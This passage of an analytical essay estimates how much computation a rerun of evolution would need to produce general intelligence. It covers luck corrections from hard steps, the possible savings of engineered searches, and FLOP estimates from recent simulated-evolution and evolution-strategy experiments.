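Erdil used ten hard steps, which gave a correction factor of 100. Ahuja and Schmidt give Hanson's estimate as about six steps, with a plausible range of 3 to 12. They report that the correction is probably within six orders of magnitude, which would raise the anchor to at most 10^47 FLOP. Erdil's formula gives nearly seven orders of magnitude for three steps, the low end of that range. Ahuja and Schmidt warn that the result depends heavily on Hanson's model. Watson's newer estimate of two or three steps, for example, implies a correction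 of about seven to ten orders of magnitude, because a rerun needs more compute if there are fewer hard steps.

Even ten is not a true maximum, because the formula assumes that the steps are about equally hard. Suppose there were three steps that would take 10^2, 10^3 and 10^15 times as long as the planet had. Their combined chance is roughly the same 10^-20. A run extended by 6.7 orders of magnitude would almost certainly complete the two easier steps, but its chance of completing the hardest would be only about one in 200 million. The dates of the steps can't rule this out, for the same reason that the million-year lock looks like the ten-hour one. If the hardest step was the origin of life or photosynthesis, it adds no running time to a search that begins with neurons. If it was the step to human intelligence, the search needs nearly all of the extra running time.

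Earth might instead have been unlucky, in which case an average rerun would need less computation than the original. When a commenter raised this in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil answered that the absence of visible aliens is evidence of good luck somewhere in our past, unless something usually stops civilisations later. He added that all the luck could have come at an early step for which AI researchers already have an equivalent.

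He also gives an argument for making no correction. Hard steps should be separated by hundreds of millions of years, but apes became humans within about ten million. If that transition were a hard step, he argues, there would have to be around a hundred hard steps, which is very improbable given the Earth's remaining lifetime. So if everything that matters for general intelligence evolved in the last ten million years, none of it needed special luck.

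This argument confuses the length of a step with the length of the wait before it. In the model, a hard step happens in an instant after a long wait. If only apes could have taken the step to human intelligence, the wait was indeed short. In a model with five hard steps, the chance of a final wait of ten million years or less is about 1 percent. But if other animals could have taken it too, as Watson supposes, the wait lasted about 500 million years, as we would expect for a hard step. The correction would then apply to the part of evolution that a rerun would most need to include.

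## How much cheaper than nature could an engineered search be?

Allowing for luck can add many orders of magnitude to the evolution anchor, but engineers could also remove some, because natural selection is a wasteful way to search for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom list several kinds of waste they think a programmer could avoid fairly easily, but they found no good basis for choosing between total savings of 5, 10 and 25 orders of magnitude. They think the argument from evolutionary algorithms may need savings of as many as 30 orders of magnitude. The table applies their first three figures to the earlier totals, in FLOP.

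| Total before savings | Saving 5 | Saving 10 | Saving 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution anchor, 10^41 | 10^36 | 10^31 | 10^16 |
| Simple neurons, 3 × 10^44 | 3 × 10^39 | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^19 |
| Most detailed neurons, 3 × 10^51 | 3 × 10^46 | 3 × 10^41 | 3 × 10^26 |

The largest saving, 25 orders of magnitude, is hard to believe for the evolution anchor because it would leave only 10^16 FLOP, enough to run one human-sized brain for ten seconds at 10^15 FLOP/s. Simulating a single thirty-year life at that rate takes 10^24 FLOP. If the search had to test candidates for that long, it could save at most 17 orders of magnitude, even if the first candidate succeeded. A saving of 25 orders of magnitude is more plausible at the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range, where most of the computation goes into neural detail that the search may not need.

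### The savings one at a time

The estimates based on neurons already leave out the evolution of molecules and cells, so lowering the 10^41 figure to account for skipping that stage would count the same reduction in computation twice. Skipping it looks like the biggest reduction because prokaryotes outnumber insects by eleven or twelve orders of magnitude.

Starting the search later than the first neurons saves surprisingly little computation if it still simulates the whole animal kingdom. Moving the start from a billion years ago to six million years ago, when our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, would divide the total by about 170. Leaving out the other animals would save more. For example, 100,000 apes with brains running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform 2 × 10^34 FLOP in six million years, about a five-millionth of the anchor. But engineers would first have to build something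 as capable as an ape.

Engineers could also select for intelligence directly. In nature, a cleverer animal leaves more offspring only if the benefits of its brain outweigh the disadvantages. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a cleverer animal can need more energy and a longer childhood, and that in a very deadly environment few animals live long enough to benefit from learning. Much of natural selection also acts on unrelated traits, such as immune systems that have to keep up with parasites.

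A rule from animal breeding gives a rough idea of how much faster direct selection would be. For a given proportion of survivors, a trait improves at a rate proportional to its correlation with reproductive success. If intelligence explained 1 percent of the variation in how many offspring animals had, the correlation would be 0.1, and selecting for intelligence alone would improve it ten times as fast. The gain would be much larger if natural selection usually had no effect on intelligence or reduced it.

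But direct selection works only if the candidates score differently on the test. In *AI-GAs*, the computer scientist Jeff Clune (2019) borrows an example from Stanley and Lehman, who imagined trying to evolve human-level intelligence by giving IQ tests to bacteria. Every bacterium would score zero, so selection couldn't favour any of them. Clune worries even more about tests that reward the wrong improvements and lead the search into a dead end. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a smooth series of increasingly difficult tests. That would help, but someone would have to know which easy tests lead towards intelligence.

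Evolution also keeps producing mutations that reliably kill. If nine in ten offspring carried one, avoiding these mutations would cut the number of candidates tenfold but the computation by much less, because most of those offspring would die before using their brains much. A related inefficiency, which Shulman and Bostrom mention, may matter more. Evolution makes no use of statistical similarities in the effects of different mutations, whereas a program that learned to predict which changes were promising could skip many of the tests.

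A population can also get stuck at a local optimum, a design that is better than all its close variants but worse than something quite different. Engineers could notice this and make the search explore more widely. Clune describes quality diversity algorithms, which keep the best candidate of each kind, such as the fastest tall robot and the fastest short one. If a variant of the tall robot is short and faster than the current best short robot, it takes that robot's place. The search can therefore escape a local optimum by a route that nobody planned.

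Avoiding such delays would save little compared with evolution on Earth. If evolution was stuck for half of the billion years, removing the delay would only halve the total. Avoiding delays could matter far more in a rerun less lucky than Earth. With two or three hard steps, the correction for luck was about seven to ten orders of magnitude, and engineers who knew how to get past one of the steps could avoid part of it.

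Shorter tests would reduce computation more predictably, since testing takes most of it. A one-day test of a human-sized brain takes about 10^20 FLOP, roughly a ten-thousandth of the computation for a thirty-year life. The same reduction would shorten the test of a worm that lives for a month to about four minutes. Combined with the tenfold gain from direct selection, this would reduce the total by five orders of magnitude, the lowest of Shulman and Bostrom's figures. But a one-day test can't show whether an agent would learn a language or a trade over several years.

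### Letting the agents learn

An agent that learns during its life needs less information in its genome. The essay *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* distinguishes an outer algorithm, natural selection, from the inner algorithm it edits, the brain. Natural selection doesn't have to discover everything an adult knows if it can produce a brain that learns.

Suppose a skill works only when 30 switches in the brain are all set correctly, and 29 correct settings are no better than none. Searching through genomes alone would take about a billion tests. If each animal could try a thousand settings of ten switches during its life, its genome would have to get only the other 20 right, which would take about a million tests. The animals would still try about a billion combinations altogether, but learning would save computation because trying another setting usually takes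 much less computation than simulating another life.

Learning also makes the problem smoother. An animal born with 25 correct settings has only five left to find, so it acquires the skill sooner than one born with 20, and selection can favour it. A brain that learned by a better method than guessing would gain even more.

When a search combines evolution with training, it can be unclear what selection contributes. A reviewer raised this about *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* and asked the researchers to compare their method with training a network briefly, adding random noise and training it again, without any selection. If that worked as well, they could replace the population with a single candidate and avoid the computation for all the others.

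### How much information can selection add?

Biologists have also tried to calculate a speed limit for evolution. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, measures selection in bits, where each halving of the possibilities counts as one bit. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to reproduce, selection keeps one in eight, which is three bits.

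Shulman and Bostrom cite the physicist David MacKay, who used a simple model to calculate how much a population could gain from selection. Each genome is a string of G bits, and its fitness is the number of correct bits. In each generation, the population doubles and the fitter half survives.

Without sex, each child is a copy of one parent with a few random changes. Once most of the bits are correct, most changes do harm, so the mutation rate has to stay low. The population gains at most roughly one correct bit per generation. With sex, a child takes each bit at random from one of two parents. Some children get more than their share of the correct bits, and selection can act on all of these differences at once. If f is the fraction of bits that are already correct, the gain is:

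correct bits gained per generation ≈ 0.62 × √(G × f × (1 − f))

For example, suppose a genome has 10,000 bits and half of them are correct. With sex, the population gains about 0.62 × √2,500 = 31 correct bits in the first generation. The gains shrink as fewer wrong bits remain. Correcting nearly all of them takes about 250 generations with sex, compared with roughly 10,000 with mutation alone. The advantage grows with the square root of the genome's length, so for a million bits, sex would make the search about 400 times as fast.

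Programmers can use the same trick. Andrews and Salzberg, in *Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution*, generalised MacKay's models to help compare genetic algorithms with stochastic hill-climbing, a search that makes random changes and keeps those that help. But the model strongly favours sex, because each correct bit is equally useful whatever the others are. The parts of a brain depend on one another, so a child that inherits half of one working design and half of another may have a brain that doesn't work at all.

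Mutation also limits how much information a genome can keep. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* presents Yudkowsky's argument, which uses Worden's estimate that mammals undergo on the order of one bit of selection per generation. Copying errors change about one DNA base in 10^8 per generation. If removing each harmful error takes about one bit of selection, mammals can maintain at most about 10^8 meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes. MacKay's faster rate would allow more. The limit doesn't apply to a computer, which can copy a genome without errors.

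Limits like these can help with a price, but only together with the other factors. Suppose the search had to find all 25 megabytes, or 2 × 10^8 bits, at one bit per generation. With 1,000 candidates in each generation and a thirty-year human life for each test, it would need:

1,000 candidates × 2 × 10^8 generations × 10^24 FLOP = 2 × 10^35 FLOP

One-day tests would reduce that to about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Both figures are far below the anchor, but they assume that every generation adds a useful bit. On a flat or misleading fitness landscape, a population can undergo strong selection for a very long time without getting closer to intelligence.

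The limits also apply only to information that selection puts into the genome. They don't set a minimum cost for AI, because engineers can write some of that information themselves or let the agents learn it. Harsher selection helps less. Keeping one candidate in 1,024 instead of one in two raises the information gained from selection from one bit per generation to ten, but each survivor requires 512 times as many tests. The search might finish in a tenth of the generations and still use about fifty times as much computation.

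### Evolution against gradient descent

Engineers usually train neural networks by a different method, gradient descent. A network's parameters are numbers that set the strength of its connections. The training program measures the network's error on some task, then works backwards through the calculation to find how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. It adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error most quickly, and repeats. Each step takes about three times as much computation as running the network, whether there are a thousand parameters or a billion.

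A basic evolutionary algorithm gets only a score from each test. To find out what each of a million parameters does, it could change them one at a time, which would take a million tests. Changing them all at random doesn't help much. With n parameters, the useful part of a random change is typically only about 1/√n of its length, and the rest is sideways movement. Larger changes don't make up for this, because the sideways movement increases the error. If the error is equally sensitive in every direction, a random change achieves about 1/n as much as a gradient step. Even the best of 1,000 random changes achieves only about ten times as much as a typical random change that reduces the error.

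The penalty can be much smaller in practice. In many trained networks, the error is sensitive to parameter changes in relatively few directions, and large random changes in the others do little harm. The penalty then depends on the number of sensitive directions, which may be far below the number of parameters.

Evolution and gradient descent are also more closely related than they look. *GO-EA in the light of SGD* (2023) presents a simple class of evolutionary algorithms, based on a model from population genetics, that approximates stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent. The approximation held in theory and in a test on recognising handwritten digits. Evolution can still take more computation, because even if selection moves a population in the right direction on average, it needs a large number of tests to do so.

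The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn argues that forecasters should give the evolution anchor less weight because SGD is much more efficient than evolutionary algorithms and engineers can skip large parts of evolution by building in human knowledge. Ahuja and Schmidt report that he cut the anchor's weight from 10 percent in Cotra's forecast to 3 percent. They list the effect on the anchor itself as downward but unquantified.

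Hobbhahn's argument is convincing if the anchor is meant to estimate what modern training will cost. It matters less for someone who wants to rerun evolution, because gradient descent can't replace all of natural selection. Gradient descent has to trace the error back through the calculation to each parameter. This is hard to do for the number of neurons in a brain, or for the shape of a body that a predator either catches or doesn't. An evolutionary algorithm only requires a comparison of how well the candidates did. Engineers could therefore use evolution to select the design and gradient descent to train each candidate. Evolution would then search perhaps hundreds of choices instead of billions of parameters, although each test would include a whole training run.

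### What the shortcuts might leave out

Jennifer Lin's review of Cotra's report gives a reason to expect the search to need more computation. She suggests finding the set of possible brain designs that evolution searched, then calculating how much computation various methods would need to find a human brain, or some other general intelligence, in that set. The set seems to her much larger than the set of designs available to AI researchers in 2020, "in a way that we don't even know how to specify". Signals in the brain travel both forwards and backwards through a complicated network, and its state changes from moment to moment by more complicated rules than those of artificial networks. The brain's structure also changes during life, while most artificial networks keep the structure they start with.

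Lin proposes that trying every design in turn could give an upper bound, but the bound would be far too high to be useful. Just 140 yes-or-no choices allow more than 10^42 designs, and testing them all for one simulated human life each would take more than 10^66 FLOP.

Her point about what to include is harder to answer. An engineer can make the search cheaper by considering fewer designs, but nobody can check beforehand that the remaining ones include a general intelligence. They don't have to include the human brain, so even a small selection may be enough if many different designs would work. If very few would, an engineer could cut the cost by ten orders of magnitude and leave out every design that works.

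Simplifying the test carries a similar risk. Clune argues that no amount of practice at Go would teach a program to write poetry or do science, because the game never changes. Animals had to cope with weather, hunger, disease and each other, often at the same time. Some combination of these pressures may have favored brains that could handle unfamiliar problems.

It is also hard to tell which pressures were irrelevant. Shulman and Bostrom reasonably count the contest between immune systems and parasites as wasted effort. But many biologists think parasites are one reason sexual reproduction persists, and in MacKay's model sex speeds up the search enormously. Engineers can program recombination without simulating parasites because they already know it is useful, but they don't know which other products of evolution general intelligence depends on.

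### Clune's plan for buying the savings

Clune proposes to have a program discover much of what engineers don't know. An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would start from simple ingredients and learn how to produce general AI, by which he roughly means AI at least as smart as people. One part of the program would search for network designs, another would search for better ways of learning, and a third, which he considers the hardest, would invent the environments in which the agents learn. He aims to capture what made natural evolution so productive without needing "a planet-sized computer".

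He and his colleagues took a first step towards inventing environments with a program called POET. It begins with a simulated walking robot on an easy obstacle course. When the robot does well enough, the program copies the course, makes a small change such as a wider gap, and trains a copy of the robot on it. It rejects new courses that are much too hard or too easy for the existing robots. It also tries robots on one another's courses, so it can replace a stuck robot with one that learned something useful elsewhere.

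A program like this could supply the smooth series of tests that direct selection needs, without anyone having to know the series in advance. It also aims to avoid misleading goals by developing many skills at once. Clune illustrates the problem with the microwave oven, which came from radar technology and which nobody would have invented by rewarding engineers for heating food a little faster each year.

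POET's courses can vary only in a few ways, such as the roughness of the ground and the size of the gaps, so they will never contain a door or a game of chess. Clune would like a generator that could produce any environment at all, but he admits that it might create too many possibilities to search. He also hasn't settled how the program should score an environment. His most promising idea is to reward environments in which agents make progress, and in which experience from earlier environments helps them learn faster than beginners.

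Clune predicts that this approach will "shave orders of magnitude" off the computation that evolution needed, but he doesn't estimate how many. He says it is not an evolutionary approach, because gradient descent or another method could run the outer search. He concedes that building AI by hand takes less computation. But he thought, with high uncertainty, that an AI-GA was more likely to produce general AI first, because learned systems have tended to overtake hand-designed ones as computers have improved.

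Much of the computation comes from putting one search inside another. If training one agent in one environment takes 10^15 FLOP, comparing 1,000 network designs in that environment takes 10^18, and doing so in a million environments takes 10^24. The outer searches have to save more computation than they use. In one of Clune's experiments, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits four times faster from images generated by another network than from real ones. But the generating network also had to be trained, and each round of its training included training a new digit-recognition network from scratch.

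## What have simulated populations achieved, and with how much computation?

Nobody has run an evolutionary search on anything like the scale of the evolution anchor, so estimates of what engineers could save remain untested. Smaller experiments do show how much computation it has taken to evolve simple behaviour. Researchers seldom report totals in FLOP, but two calculations bracket them. Running a neural network once takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so:

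computation in the agents' networks = 2 × parameters × agents × steps

This matches what Cotra counted in animals. The other calculation multiplies the hardware's peak speed by the running time, which gives an upper limit on all the computation done, including simulating the world. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) gives the peak speed of an H100 graphics processor (GPU) as about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic.

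### A world without a reward signal

Researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute evolved agents without giving them a goal or a score (Bejjani, Van Amburg et al., 2025). *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* describes the agents' world, a grid of land and water with up to 1,024 by 1,024 cells. Agents need water, energy and biomass, and an agent that has gathered enough can produce a copy of itself with small random changes to its neural network. The network has about 22,500 parameters and no memory, and it doesn't change during the agent's life. Agents die when they run short of supplies, are killed by another agent, or reach old age. Births happen at any time, so a run has no separate generations.

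The total biomass never changes, and when an agent dies, its biomass stays where it died. In a world with a beach, agents that wandered ashore often couldn't find their way back to the water. Their deaths gradually moved biomass onto the land, until too little remained in the water to feed the population. Some populations evolved a solution the researchers call mining, in which agents walk inland to eat and then return to the water.

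Whether mining evolved depended on the size of the world and on whether the agents had a compass. The table gives the results of four runs of each kind and the time one H100 takes for a full run of two million steps.

| World (cells) | Hours per full run | Mining, with compass | Died out, with compass | Mining, no compass | Died out, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 0.7 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
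| 128 × 128 | 1.0 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 1.8 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 2.9 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 10.1 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The researchers tested whether a large world does better only because it amounts to many small ones running side by side. They compared four runs of the 512-cell world with 16 runs of the 256-cell world and 64 runs of the 128-cell world, so that each set had the same total area and the same number of agents at the start. Agents with a compass evolved mining in all four of the largest worlds and in 15 of the 16 medium ones, but only unreliably in the smallest, where many populations died out. The four large runs also needed the least time, about 12 GPU-hours, compared with up to 64 for the small ones. With a fixed amount of computation, it would therefore be better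 to run a few large worlds than many small ones, at least up to the size at which the behaviour appears every time.

In another experiment, the whole world was water and agents could attack one another. Some could see the 7 by 7 patch of cells around them. In the largest world, sighted populations averaged about 63,000 agents, the largest in the study, compared with about 23,000 for blind ones. Sighted agents moved less, ate more and seldom attacked, but they killed in about three of every four attacks. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John 2026), the institute's own account of the work, includes a picture of a 1,024 by 1,024 world with 10,000 agents. Bejjani and his co-authors cite two earlier, broadly similar simulations that had at most 128 and 256 agents.

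The sighted runs in the largest world stopped at 1.7 million steps because GPU time was limited. Their networks performed:

2 × 22,500 parameters × 63,000 agents × 1.7 million steps ≈ 5 × 10^15 FLOP

At the measured speed of 40 steps a second, such a run takes about 12 hours. The GPU could have performed at most 4 × 10^19 FLOP in that time, nearly 10,000 times what the networks needed.

Some of that difference is idle capacity, because no program keeps a GPU fully busy. Fetching the networks' weights from memory explains little of it, since reading every weight once per step would use only about 3 percent of the H100's memory bandwidth. Most of the running time probably went to simulating the terrain, the flow of water, the sensors, and the births and deaths, even though this world is far cruder than Minecraft. The running time therefore supports the earlier calculation that, for agents with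 very small brains, the world can take more computing than the brains do.

### Evolved eyes and bodies

Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025) evolved eyes together with the networks that use them. Their study, *What if Eye...?*, was led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and appeared in *Science Advances* in December. The first agents each had a single light-sensing cell and a small brain, and lived in a simulated world with realistic physics. The agents' genes control where the eyes sit, how far they see to each side, how many light receptors they have, how wide the pupil opens, and how much the brain can learn.

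Agents that had to move through a maze as fast as possible evolved eyes spread around the body with a wide view, while agents that had to find food and avoid poison evolved sharp, forward-facing eyes more like a camera. When the researchers also allowed genes for bending light, the eyes changed from an open patch to a cup, then to a pinhole, and finally to a lens. A pinhole gives a sharp image but lets in little light, whereas a lens can give a sharp image with a wide pupil.

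This search is much smaller than the millions of years of evolution that the project's website describes it as replaying. The researchers had already decided that an eye has a pupil, receptors and perhaps a lens, so selection only had to choose among these parts and adjust them. Selection didn't have to supply the behaviour either. According to MIT's *A “scientific sandbox” lets researchers explore the evolution of vision systems*, each agent learns its task during its life by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error with rewards. Testing each candidate therefore requires a training run, so the number of candidates is a poor guide to the amount of computation.

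The 2021 Stanford experiment, in which Gupta and his colleagues evolved bodies in simple and complex surroundings, has the same structure. According to Stanford HAI, each run began with 576 bodies made of a round head and jointed limbs, all with the same kind of network and the same learning method. After training, the bodies competed in groups of four, and the winner of each group produced one offspring with a single change to its limbs or joints. The run ended once 4,000 bodies had been trained, when the survivors had an average of ten generations of ancestors. The best bodies then learned the same task in half the time their earliest ancestors had needed.

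The Stanford search tested only 4,000 candidates, while Winfield's typical search for a robot controller with 100 neurons tests 100,000. The Stanford search needed so few because the skills came mostly from learning, and selection only had to find bodies that made learning easier. Combining evolution with learning therefore made the search smaller, though the skills were ones such as crossing rough ground and pushing a box.

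This kind of experiment goes back to Karl Sims, who evolved bodies and brains together in 1994. Hahm explains in *Designing Naturalistic Simulations for Evolving AGI Species* that Sims encoded each creature compactly as a network diagram. Every body part had its own small neural circuit and could carry sensors or a joint that applied force. Some creatures competed with each other physically. Later researchers have added learning during life, richer tasks, much larger populations and evolvable eyes. Their agents are more capable, but three decades after Sims's work, the skills they evolve are still the kind small animals have, such as moving, finding food and catching prey.

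### Evolution strategies for large networks

Much more computation has gone into a different kind of evolutionary algorithm, the evolution strategy. The program keeps one network instead of a varied population. In each generation it makes many copies of the network with small random changes, scores them, and shifts the network towards the changes that scored well. It then discards the copies before the next generation.

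When the networks are large, the GPU spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, because every copy has its own. Sarkar and his colleagues reduced this problem with a method called EGGROLL, which builds each random change by multiplying two short lists of numbers together. For a layer with 4,096 by 4,096 weights, two lists of 4,096 numbers replace nearly 17 million random numbers. All the copies can also share the original weights. EGGROLL made training with large populations about a hundred times faster for models with billions of parameters.

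Changes built this way are far less varied than fully random ones, but that seems to do little harm. Kaya and Hashemi calculate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) that these changes add only about 0.1 percent to the random error in a layer of this width, assuming that small changes affect the score almost linearly. They also found a way to test each change once instead of twice. Given the same running time, their version did better in 11 of 14 comparisons, on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and significantly worse in none.

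EGGROLL's saving wouldn't apply directly to a population like the Kempner Institute's, because it depends on every copy being a slight variation on one network. Agents from long-separated lineages have no common set of weights.

The largest population in Sarkar and colleagues' paper had 1,048,576 members, though it ran on a single GPU. An influential set of experiments from 2017, by Salimans and colleagues, had used at most 1,440. The larger population trained a small language model from scratch to predict the next character of a text. The model's formula for size gives it about 4.9 million parameters, and each copy read 100 characters before the program updated the weights. One generation therefore took:

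2 × 4.9 million parameters × 100 characters × 1,048,576 copies ≈ 10^15 operations

Five generations of this search took as many operations as the Kempner agents' networks performed in an entire run, though the search used 8-bit whole numbers, which take less work to process than floating-point ones.

The evolved model predicted text slightly better than a network of similar dimensions that the researchers trained by ordinary gradient descent, with an error of 3.40 bits per byte against 3.58, but it needed about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The difference in arithmetic was probably much larger, because gradient descent used only 16 sequences of text at a time, which leaves most of a GPU idle. If each of those sequences also covered 100 characters, evolution did roughly 20,000 times as much arithmetic per update. The comparison is rough because the two networks had different designs, but it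 gives no sign that evolution can replace gradient descent, where gradient descent works, without using far more computation.

The researchers also used EGGROLL to improve language models that others had already trained. After 12 hours on 32 GPUs, a model with 14 billion parameters went from solving 13 percent of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition to solving 30 percent. On the 2025 problems it went from 7 to 33 percent, but on a harder competition only from 11 to 13 percent. The largest run used a model with 7 billion parameters and 128 GPUs, for either 12 or 24 hours (the paper gives both). At the H100's peak speed, 24 hours would come to:

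128 GPUs × 10^15 FLOP/s × 86,400 seconds ≈ 10^22 FLOP

This run is better evidence about the scale on which engineers can run evolutionary algorithms than about what evolution can invent, because the model could already read and reason before the search began. Sarkar and colleagues also prove that, in very large networks and with small enough changes, the average update approaches the gradient. In those conditions, an evolution strategy estimates by trial and error the direction that gradient descent calculates directly. It is useful when nobody can calculate a gradient, but it doesn't explore a variety of designs as natural selection does.

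Some evolutionary searches use a trained language model to propose the changes. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, the candidates are computer programs. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, a language model receives some of the better-scoring programs and writes new versions, which an automatic evaluator then scores. These changes are far from random, because the model has learned from human writing which changes to a program are likely to make sense. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), which applies the same approach to a problem in combinatorics, notes that the search relies on the existing abilities of pretrained models. The total computation therefore includes training the model as well as running the search. Training GPT-3 alone took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly 30 times the upper limit for the largest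 EGGROLL run, and GPT-3 learned from text written by people, whose intelligence had already evolved. AlphaEvolve's successes show that evolution can be very useful to someone who already has a capable AI, but they don't indicate how much computation it would take to evolve one from simple beginnings.

### Hahm's design for evolving general agents

Most of these experiments were designed to produce particular skills or to study evolution. In 2022 Christian Hahm, a computer scientist at Temple University, proposed a simulation for evolving agents with general intelligence. He didn't build it or publish an estimate of the computation it would take.

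Hahm's world would contain a fixed stock of virtual "atoms" of several types. Plants, bodies and food would all be made of them, so an agent would have to eat the right atoms before it could produce a child. A light receptor might require two red atoms and two green ones. When an agent's energy fell too low, its body would signal a desire for a sweet taste, and the agent would have to work out how to satisfy it. The agents would have no explicit score, because Hahm argues that people don't agree on how to measure intelligence and that scoring candidates by a single number encourages them to find tricks.

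He also warns that such a simulation could fail if the world is too gentle to give agents a reason to improve, or so harsh that they all die. It could also stall if the difficulty is fixed, because a species that masters it multiplies and stops growing more complex. Hahm proposes confining the agents in a limited space with limited resources, so that each species has to keep up with the others. He expects the resulting arms race to prevent a plateau.

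The Kempner world has several of these features, including a constant stock of biomass, reproduction that uses up resources, and no score, and in some runs agents could kill each other. This makes part of the proposal seem practicable. But Hahm leaves the much harder part, designing a general-purpose AI system, to someone else. All his agents would run on an existing system of this kind, and evolution would adjust its settings and give it a body. He expects the results to resemble primitive animals more than people. Even if the proposal worked, it would show only how much computation it takes to tune a general intelligence that engineers had already designed.

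### Does more scale keep helping?

In the Kempner experiments, larger worlds mainly made behaviours evolve more reliably. Agents with a compass sometimes evolved mining even in the smallest world, and they did so in all four of the original runs in the world of 256 by 256 cells. The largest world took more than five times as long to run and did no better by that measure. Size mattered more for agents without a compass. In the main experiments, they evolved mining on the beach only in the largest world, in one of four runs. In a separate test with a starting population four times as large, they also evolved it in one of four runs in the 256 by 256 world.

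Running the simulations for longer added little. The main experiments with a compass produced mining in 30 runs across five kinds of terrain, and it always began within the first 145,000 of the two million steps. In a run that the researchers present as typical, the miners had cleared the beach by step 200,000, and the population changed only slightly in the remaining nine-tenths of the run. In the largest world, biomass later built up again in places and groups of agents went back to mining it, but this was not a new skill.

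Larger brains didn't help either. In the 256-cell world, enlarging a two-layer network from 9,000 to 61,000 parameters made little or no difference to mining or survival. In the 512-cell world, even agents with 8,000 parameters mined consistently. Networks with an extra layer did worse in the smaller world, where half of their populations died out, but consistently survived and mined in the larger one. Bejjani and his co-authors suggest that a bigger network takes longer to search, and that a bigger population makes up for this by exploring more. That may be right, but these agents also had little use for a bigger brain, because they had no memory and so couldn't have learned a route or recognised an enemy they had met before.

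Wider vision soon stopped helping for a similar reason. In the 512-cell water world, sighted populations averaged 16,739 agents with a 7 by 7 view and 16,744 with a 9 by 9 view.

Tiwary and colleagues found a related limit in their evolved eyes. As brains grew, performance improved along a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in size cut the remaining shortfall by a similar proportion. But this continued only if the eyes also became sharper. With blurred vision, enlarging the brain soon stopped helping. Sarkar and colleagues found the same pattern with evolution strategies. When they used only four sequences of text at a time, a population of a million did almost no better than one of 262,000. With more text at a time, the larger population did better.

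Progress therefore levels off in each experiment when one ingredient grows and the others don't. These plateaus don't prove that simulated evolution has a general ceiling, because the researchers could often raise performance by enlarging something else. But nobody knows which ingredient will limit progress next, so a planner can't safely extrapolate a curve for population size or running time to human-level intelligence. Some ingredients, such as a steady supply of new problems in the simulated world, may also be hard to produce with computation alone.

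The Kempner team plans to spread its worlds over several GPUs. Aaron Walsman, who led the work, hopes that larger simulations will produce behaviour like that of an octopus or a bird. John reports that Walsman asked whether that would take a world of enormous scale or only a small, well-designed one, and answered, "We don't know yet."

### How far the experiments lie below 10^41 FLOP

The table compares the evolution anchor with the most computation the hardware could have performed in three of these runs, at 10^15 FLOP/s per GPU.

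| Run | Hardware and time | Upper limit (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude below 10^41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kempner, largest world with sighted agents | 1 GPU, 12 hours | 4 × 10^19 | 21 |
| EGGROLL, 14-billion-parameter model | 32 GPUs, 12 hours | 1.4 × 10^21 | 20 |
| EGGROLL, 7-billion-parameter model | 128 GPUs, up to 24 hours | 1.1 × 10^22 | 19 |

The largest published run is thus about 19 orders of magnitude short of the anchor, though companies may have done larger unpublished ones. The upper limit on its computation would be enough to run one human-sized brain for about four months, at 10^15 FLOP/s. But that run started from a trained language model, so the Kempner world resembles natural evolution more closely, on a small scale. Its agents' networks used 5 × 10^15 FLOP, which is 25 orders of magnitude below the anchor. That is about as much computation as 16,000 nematodes perform in a year,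 by Cotra's figures, or as a human-sized brain would perform in five seconds.

The largest reduction that Shulman and Bostrom mention would bring the anchor down to only about twice the computation that the Kempner agents' networks used, and that computation produced foraging and predation. No network with 22,500 parameters and no memory could have reached human-level intelligence, however good the search, so it would be unfair to count this as a failed attempt.

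## Would custom hardware or real robots beat virtual runs?

The largest experiments so far ran on graphics processors, which can run many kinds of program. Engineers could instead build chips that do little except run and select simulated brains, which would make each operation cheaper. They could also put the evolving brains into physical robots. This would avoid the cost of simulating a world, but every test would take as long as it does in real life.

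### Where a special chip gains

A general-purpose processor spends much of its time and energy fetching instructions and data and writing results back to memory, rather than doing arithmetic. Engineers can wire a single task into a chip's circuits, so that it has no instructions to fetch. They can also store each neuron's state beside the circuit that updates it, which avoids most of the data movement, and use only as many bits as the task needs. The earlier figures suggest how much low precision and specialised circuits together improve efficiency. NVIDIA's Rubin chips perform about 240 times as many operations per joule at four-bit precision as El Capitan does at high precision, although that compares a manufacturer's peak figure with a supercomputer's actual performance.

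*GeneSys* (2018) presents two chip designs for NEAT, a method that evolves a network's connections as well as their strengths. One design speeds up the evolution and the other runs the networks. The designers' optimised versions for ordinary processors and GPUs used a lot of power and ran slowly because they had to copy data in memory. Software can also help. *TensorNEAT* (2025) describes a library that runs NEAT in parallel on GPUs and works with Brax, a physics simulator that also runs on GPUs.

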